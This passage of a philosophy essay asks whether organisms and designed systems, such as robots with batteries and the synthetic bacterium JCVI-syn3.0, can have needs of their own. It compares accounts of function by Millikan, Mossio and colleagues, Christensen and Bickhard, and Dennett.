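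Dennett describes a world in which engineers with foresight had shaped organisms throughout the history of life. Biologists there might be unable to tell the engineers' work from that of natural selection unless the engineers had left a signature. The Houston company NovaGene adopted a policy of leaving one, spelling out an approximation of its name in unused stretches of its products' DNA. Suppose two bacteria differ only in that one carries such a signature. Both starve if they run out of sugar, so it would be odd to say that only the unsigned one needed it.

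Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, questions whether natural selection is enough like a designer for such comparisons. Elliott Sober had argued that selection only eliminates. If a mutation gives a female cat sharper teeth and her daughter inherits them, the mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has sharp teeth. She would have had them even if her blunt-toothed uncle had not died young. Karen Neander replied that selection does help to explain such traits when its effects build up over many generations. Nanay concludes that anyone who treats selection as our designer is relying on a very controversial claim.

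The parity argument about needs doesn't depend on whether selection explains why a particular cat needs meat. If Sober is right that it doesn't, mutation and inheritance made the cat dependent on meat. The need still belongs to the cat, even though its cause lay outside the cat.

Dennett accepts the parity but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes about intentionality, the property of being about something, as a shopping list is about groceries. A common argument against thinking machines is that a computer's states are about things only because programmers gave them that role. Dennett replies that the same is true of us. In a passage Nanay quotes, he calls our intentionality "highly derived", in just the way a robot's or a map's is, because natural selection designed us as survival machines for our genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett was surprised that philosophers dismissed this as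 too radical, since nobody disputes the biology behind it.

Dennett's view, applied to needs, would imply that step 2 is false. A bacterium's need for sugar would be no more its own than a robot's need for electricity, and all needs would be derived. The parity argument therefore shows only that origin can't distinguish organisms from machines, not whether both have needs of their own or neither does.

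What an organism needs can differ from what serves its genes. Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to their rivers and die soon after they spawn, which spreads their genes but destroys the fish. If a salmon needed only what served its genes, we would have to say that a starving salmon lacked nothing. It makes more sense to distinguish what a trait evolved to achieve from what keeps the animal alive.

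### What the system is doing now

In their reply, enactivists agree that a need with an outside origin can still be the system's own, but they hold that this depends on how the system is organized now. For example, sugar is good for a bacterium because of the bacterium's present chemistry, even though its ancestry explains how it came to depend on sugar.

Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, argue that organisms and artifacts both exist partly because of their effects, but that only in organisms is the process linking effect to existence internal. A heart pumps blood, which keeps alive the body that maintains the heart. A corkscrew opens bottles, but it exists because a manufacturer makes corkscrews for people who want bottles opened. Gambarotto and Mossio add that natural selection doesn't explain away the organism's purpose, because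 selection needs organisms that already maintain themselves.

On this account, a designer's role matters only if the system still depends on the designer to keep existing. A chemist who assembled a cell would be a cause of its existence on the first day. If the cell then rebuilt itself, its own activity would explain why it still existed a week later.

Mossio had worked out the biological side of this account with two colleagues. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, hold that a part of a system has a function if it meets three conditions:

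1. The part contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
2. That organization in turn produces and maintains the part.
3. The system produces different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

They include the third condition because of the candle flame. In their view, even a flame has a norm, because it must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. But all its reactions contribute to one overall pattern, so we can't pick out a part with its own function. A cell makes parts that contribute in different ways. Its membrane keeps its chemicals concentrated, and its DNA serves as a template for proteins.

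An organism may also be able to maintain itself in more than one way, and Mossio and colleagues call each of these a regime of self-maintenance. A part can be necessary for the present regime but not for survival, because the organism may switch to another regime if the part fails. Likewise, an organism can need something for only one regime. *E. coli* needs glucose only for one regime, because it can live on lactose when glucose runs out, but it always needs some source of carbon.

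This account makes origin irrelevant, but if a flame has a norm of its own, it is hard to deny that it needs oxygen. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, from whom Mossio and colleagues take the example, pointed out that a flame has only one way of maintaining itself, whereas a bacterium changes its means as conditions change, by swimming on or tumbling. He called the bacterium's ability recursive self-maintenance. It is close to Di Paolo's adaptivity, and it gives us a reason to attribute needs to bacteria in a fuller sense than to flames.

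Critics doubt that organization alone can supply a norm. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, questions whether organizational accounts ground norms that don't depend on an observer. The philosopher Miguel García-Valdecasas objects that self-sustaining chemical reactions fit the definition of autopoiesis without having any purpose, and that organizational accounts can't identify who ultimately benefits. These objections apply to both natural and designed systems, so they don't support the idea that a designer makes the difference.

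### Four accounts of function

The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), explains what a thing is for by how it came to exist. Roughly, an item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items and exists because they did a certain job, as hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. An item also has a proper function if a device whose own function was to do a certain job produced it as a means of doing that job. Millikan calls this second kind a derived proper function, and it covers new inventions. She regards these functions as real even though they are derived.

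This account's great advantage is that it makes sense of failure. A can opener that has never opened a can and never will is still for opening cans, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. If functions depended only on what an item can do now, it would be hard to say what either was failing at.

Millikan accepts the strange consequence that if scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of you, its heart would have no function, because it would have no history. When the double scratched an itch, the scratching would have no purpose either. She compares the double to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't.

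The double would still die without water, just as you would, so even if Millikan's theory is right about what its heart is for, the theory can't show that the double has no needs. Conversely, a dead heart in a jar keeps its proper function even though the organism it belonged to no longer needs anything.

Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, make a related complaint about historical theories. A trait must already be useful to organisms before selection can favour it. A mutation that helps a bacterium digest a new sugar helps the first bacterium that has it, before selection has acted on it. They also point out that if we judge a part only by whether it does what selection favoured, mild short-sightedness and heart failure count as equal failures. To explain why heart failure is so much worse, we have to look at what each condition does to the animal now.

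Christensen and Bickhard define usefulness as contribution to a system that generates the conditions for its own existence. A cell is such a system because it stays in one piece by doing work, and cutting it at an arbitrary point usually kills it. A rock holds together without doing anything, and if it splits, the result is two smaller rocks. Christensen and Bickhard also count species and cities as self-generating, so anyone who bases needs on their account must accept that a city may have needs of its own, apart from those of its inhabitants.

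Dennett denies that either history or self-production ultimately determines what a thing is for. He holds that an inventor is just one more user of a device. Someone who tries to make an alarm clock may produce something useful only as a paperweight, and an obsolete mainframe can serve as a boat anchor. To find out what a thing is for, he thinks we should ask what it would be good at. Historians concluded that the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, was a model of the planets because its gear ratios would have made it an accurate one.

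Dennett extends this to robots. If a robot has changed in response to its surroundings in ways its designers didn't foresee, the designers may no longer be the best judges of what its internal states are for. We may judge better by considering what helps or harms the robot now.

The four accounts can be compared on two cases, a bacterium that forms by accident and a robot's battery gauge.

| Account | What determines a function? | Do the accidental bacterium's enzymes have functions? | Does the gauge have one? |
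|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | How the item came to exist | No | Yes, from its makers or from earlier gauges |
| Mossio and colleagues | Contribution to an organization that also produces the item | Yes | It fails their conditions for organisms; they leave artifacts for later work |
| Christensen and Bickhard | Contribution to a self-generating system | Yes | Not for the robot, unless the robot generates itself |
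| Dennett | The best interpretation of what the item is good at | Yes | Yes, as much as an organism's parts do |

None of these accounts rules out a function because a designer was involved. Millikan counts a designer as one possible source of a function. Mossio and colleagues, like Christensen and Bickhard, look at whether the system now keeps itself going, and Dennett thinks the designer's intention has no special authority. Millikan has elsewhere called it pointless to argue over the one correct analysis of function, and this section does not need to choose one. A need concerns what a whole system requires to go on existing, so the accounts based on present organization are more relevant to it than Millikan's.

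### Cells that people designed

Artificial cells are the best test of whether a designed origin matters, because people can design them and they can still have a metabolism. They range from simple vesicles to a bacterium with a synthetic genome.

In 2001 Luisi and his colleagues made vesicles from oleate, a substance found in soap, and ran two reactions at once. One produced new oleate, which joined the membranes, and the other destroyed oleate. The vesicles grew in number when production was faster and disappeared when destruction was faster. When both reactions ran at the same rate, the amount of membrane stayed roughly constant.

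The chemists decided which of these would happen by choosing the ingredients, but they couldn't save a shrinking vesicle by changing their definition of success. The limit therefore doesn't depend on that definition. There is still little reason to say the vesicles have needs, because they lack adaptivity and don't make distinct parts with distinct jobs. In these respects a vesicle is more like the flame than the bacterium.

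JCVI-syn3.0 is a much stronger case. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported designing this bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any natural organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. They started with the genome of a natural bacterium, looked for genes it could do without, and made the shortened genome chemically. They then put it into a cell of a related species, where it replaced the cell's own genome. The cell grew and divided, and its descendants built themselves according to the new genome.

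The designers gave this bacterium some of its needs. They grew it in a medium rich in glucose, so they deleted most of the genes for using other sources of carbon. As a result, the cell depends on glucose more heavily than its natural ancestor did. But although the designers created this dependence, the cell will starve without a usable source of energy no matter what anyone now calls its food.

The researchers also had to discover most of what the cell needed. They couldn't say exactly what 149 of its 473 genes did, but they kept those genes because cells without them died or grew too slowly. An engineer can look up a robot's recharging level in its program, because the program sets that level. The researchers had nothing similar to look up, because they chose which genes to delete but didn't determine whether the cell could survive without them.

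JCVI-syn3.0 also depends heavily on upkeep. It can't make many of the small molecules it needs, so it has to get them from a medium that people prepare, and it would soon die in a pond. Its needs are therefore partly derived in origin and its survival depends on others, but nobody can change what it needs by decree. If natural bacteria have needs of their own, it would be arbitrary to deny that this one does too.

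JCVI-syn3.0 is only partly artificial, since its designers edited a natural genome and used a natural cell to start it up. The cell's basic way of living came from billions of years of evolution, so the example can't show that people can create a system with needs from nothing. It does show that deliberate design can change what an organism needs without making the new need any less the organism's own.

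Bottom-up synthetic biology could answer the critic, because it tries to assemble a cell from nonliving components. Researchers have put protein-making machinery inside vesicles, but a living cell also has to renew that machinery, copy its genes and divide. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) write in *A Matter of Time* that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, although the work they cite for this dates from 2019. They think the missing element is less the ingredients than the organization, meaning how the cell's processes together produce the structures that control them.

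López-Díaz and Gershenson accept the usual contrast between the external purposes of ordinary artifacts and the internal purposes of organisms. But they treat it as one of several dimensions to examine, and don't think it can separate every organism from every possible machine. A cell built from scratch, for example, would get its purpose from its makers when they assembled it and from its own organization once it was running.

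Roth proposes a different way to tell whether an organism has made an imposed feature its own. Researchers can insert a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, into a bacterium. The bacterium's descendants may carry the plasmid for generations if it does little harm, but they tend to lose it or acquire mutations that disable it if it slows their growth. Roth takes this resistance as a sign of a self, which a computer with programmed defences lacks.

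The observation about plasmids is familiar biology, though several references in Roth's preprint are placeholders with authors such as "B. Author". But it shows less than Roth wants it to. A harmful plasmid can disappear from a population without any cell resisting it, because the cells that happen to lose it grow faster and outnumber the rest. If a bacterium does have enzymes that cut up foreign DNA, an engineer could have given it the genes for them. The bacterium would still make the enzymes itself, and they would protect it just as well.

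### Moving the "hungry" level

Artificial cells suggest a simple test for whether the standard for a need is derived. We can try to change the standard while leaving everything else alone, and see whether the conditions the system needs to exist change too.

A robot uses 10 per cent of its full charge every hour and heads for its charger when it is down to 20 per cent. After a full charge, it works for eight hours before heading back. If a programmer raises the level to 30 per cent, it heads back after seven. Its motors still stop at zero, so the change hasn't affected what the robot requires to run.

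The imaginary cell dies when its nutrient store falls below 10 units. If a biologist wrote in a notebook that the limit was 5, the cell would still die below 10. To lower the limit, the biologist would have to change the cell, for instance by giving it enzymes that work with less nutrient.

Put this way, the test seems to favour the cell decisively because it compares the cell's lethal limit with the robot's hungry level, which are different kinds of threshold. The robot's hungry level corresponds to the level at which the cell began to tumble, and both can move. A mutation could raise the cell's tumbling level from 30 units to 35 without changing the point at which the cell died. The cell's lethal limit corresponds to the point at which the robot's battery is empty, and a programmer can't move that by typing in a new number either.

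A programmer may set the battery level at which a robot counts as hungry and heads for its charger, but that level isn't arbitrary. If the trip takes 25 per cent of a full charge, a robot that leaves at 20 per cent will run out on the way, while one that leaves at 30 will arrive with 5 per cent left. A robot could learn this and adjust the level itself after nearly running out a few times. The programmer would no longer set the level, but the robot would still be adjusting it to avoid an empty battery. Whether the robot has a need of its own therefore depends on what an empty battery does to it.

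Definitions of goals in terms of set points leave this out. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, use "goal" for any preferred state that a system works towards, including the set point of a simple regulator, and they define intelligence as the ability to reach a goal by varied means. They argue that organisms can also set themselves new goals and take on new kinds of problems. This approach is useful for comparing how flexible different systems are, but under its definition the robot has a goal whether its level is 20 or 30 per cent, and whether or not anything happens to it at zero. The basis for a goal can therefore lie entirely outside the system that pursues it.

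### A battery that dies at zero

An ordinary robot survives an empty battery. But suppose that running the battery down to zero destroys it. This is plausible, since draining a lithium-ion battery too far can damage it permanently, and most packs include a circuit that cuts them off before that happens. Suppose too that the battery is sealed into the robot and nobody can replace it.

The robot now has a limit that no programmer can reset. Changing the level at which it counts as hungry may make it more or less likely to run out of charge, but running down to zero charge will destroy the battery either way. By the threshold test, the limit isn't derived in standard, because it follows from the chemistry of the battery, much as the cell's limit follows from the chemistry of its enzymes.

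However, a system can pass the test without having needs. A wine glass has a breaking point that nobody can change by relabelling it, but it doesn't need anything. The test can show that a standard isn't just somebody's choice, but not that the system keeps itself going.

The robot does more than the glass to keep itself going. A battery slowly loses charge even when idle, so a robot that stopped visiting its charger would eventually lose its battery for good. The visits preserve the battery and the battery makes the visits possible, which is a small case of the mutual dependence that enactivists look for. This is also more than the vacuum cleaner achieves by docking.

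But the battery is the only vulnerable part in the loop. The robot's wheels, motors and circuits don't depend on its visits to the charger and would remain after the battery died. The robot also preserves its battery but can't make one, so it doesn't meet Mossio and colleagues' condition that the organization must produce its parts as well as maintain them. Even a well-maintained battery wears out after enough charges, and then the robot can do nothing.

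Whether this amounts to a need depends on how much of itself a system must maintain to have needs. If a system must produce nearly all its parts, the robot has no need of its own for electricity. If a system must only preserve something that it can't act without and would otherwise lose for good, the robot has a rudimentary need. The second standard seems too generous for the enactivists' purposes, because the robot's actions don't affect whether most of it continues to exist. But the reason to deny the robot a need would then be that it maintains less of itself than a bacterium does, not that a designer put the limit there.

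It could still matter how the designer put the need there. Suppose the robot's battery could survive being empty, but an engineer had added a fuse that burned it out at zero charge. The robot would be just as ruined, but removing the fuse would remove the limit and change nothing else about how the robot worked. The Truss Link robots' instruction to let go is similar. Natural selection has given many animal cells something comparable, a program for killing themselves. A cell with that program disabled may live longer, but it still has to feed itself and replace its proteins, whereas the robot without its fuse would no longer be harmed by an empty battery.
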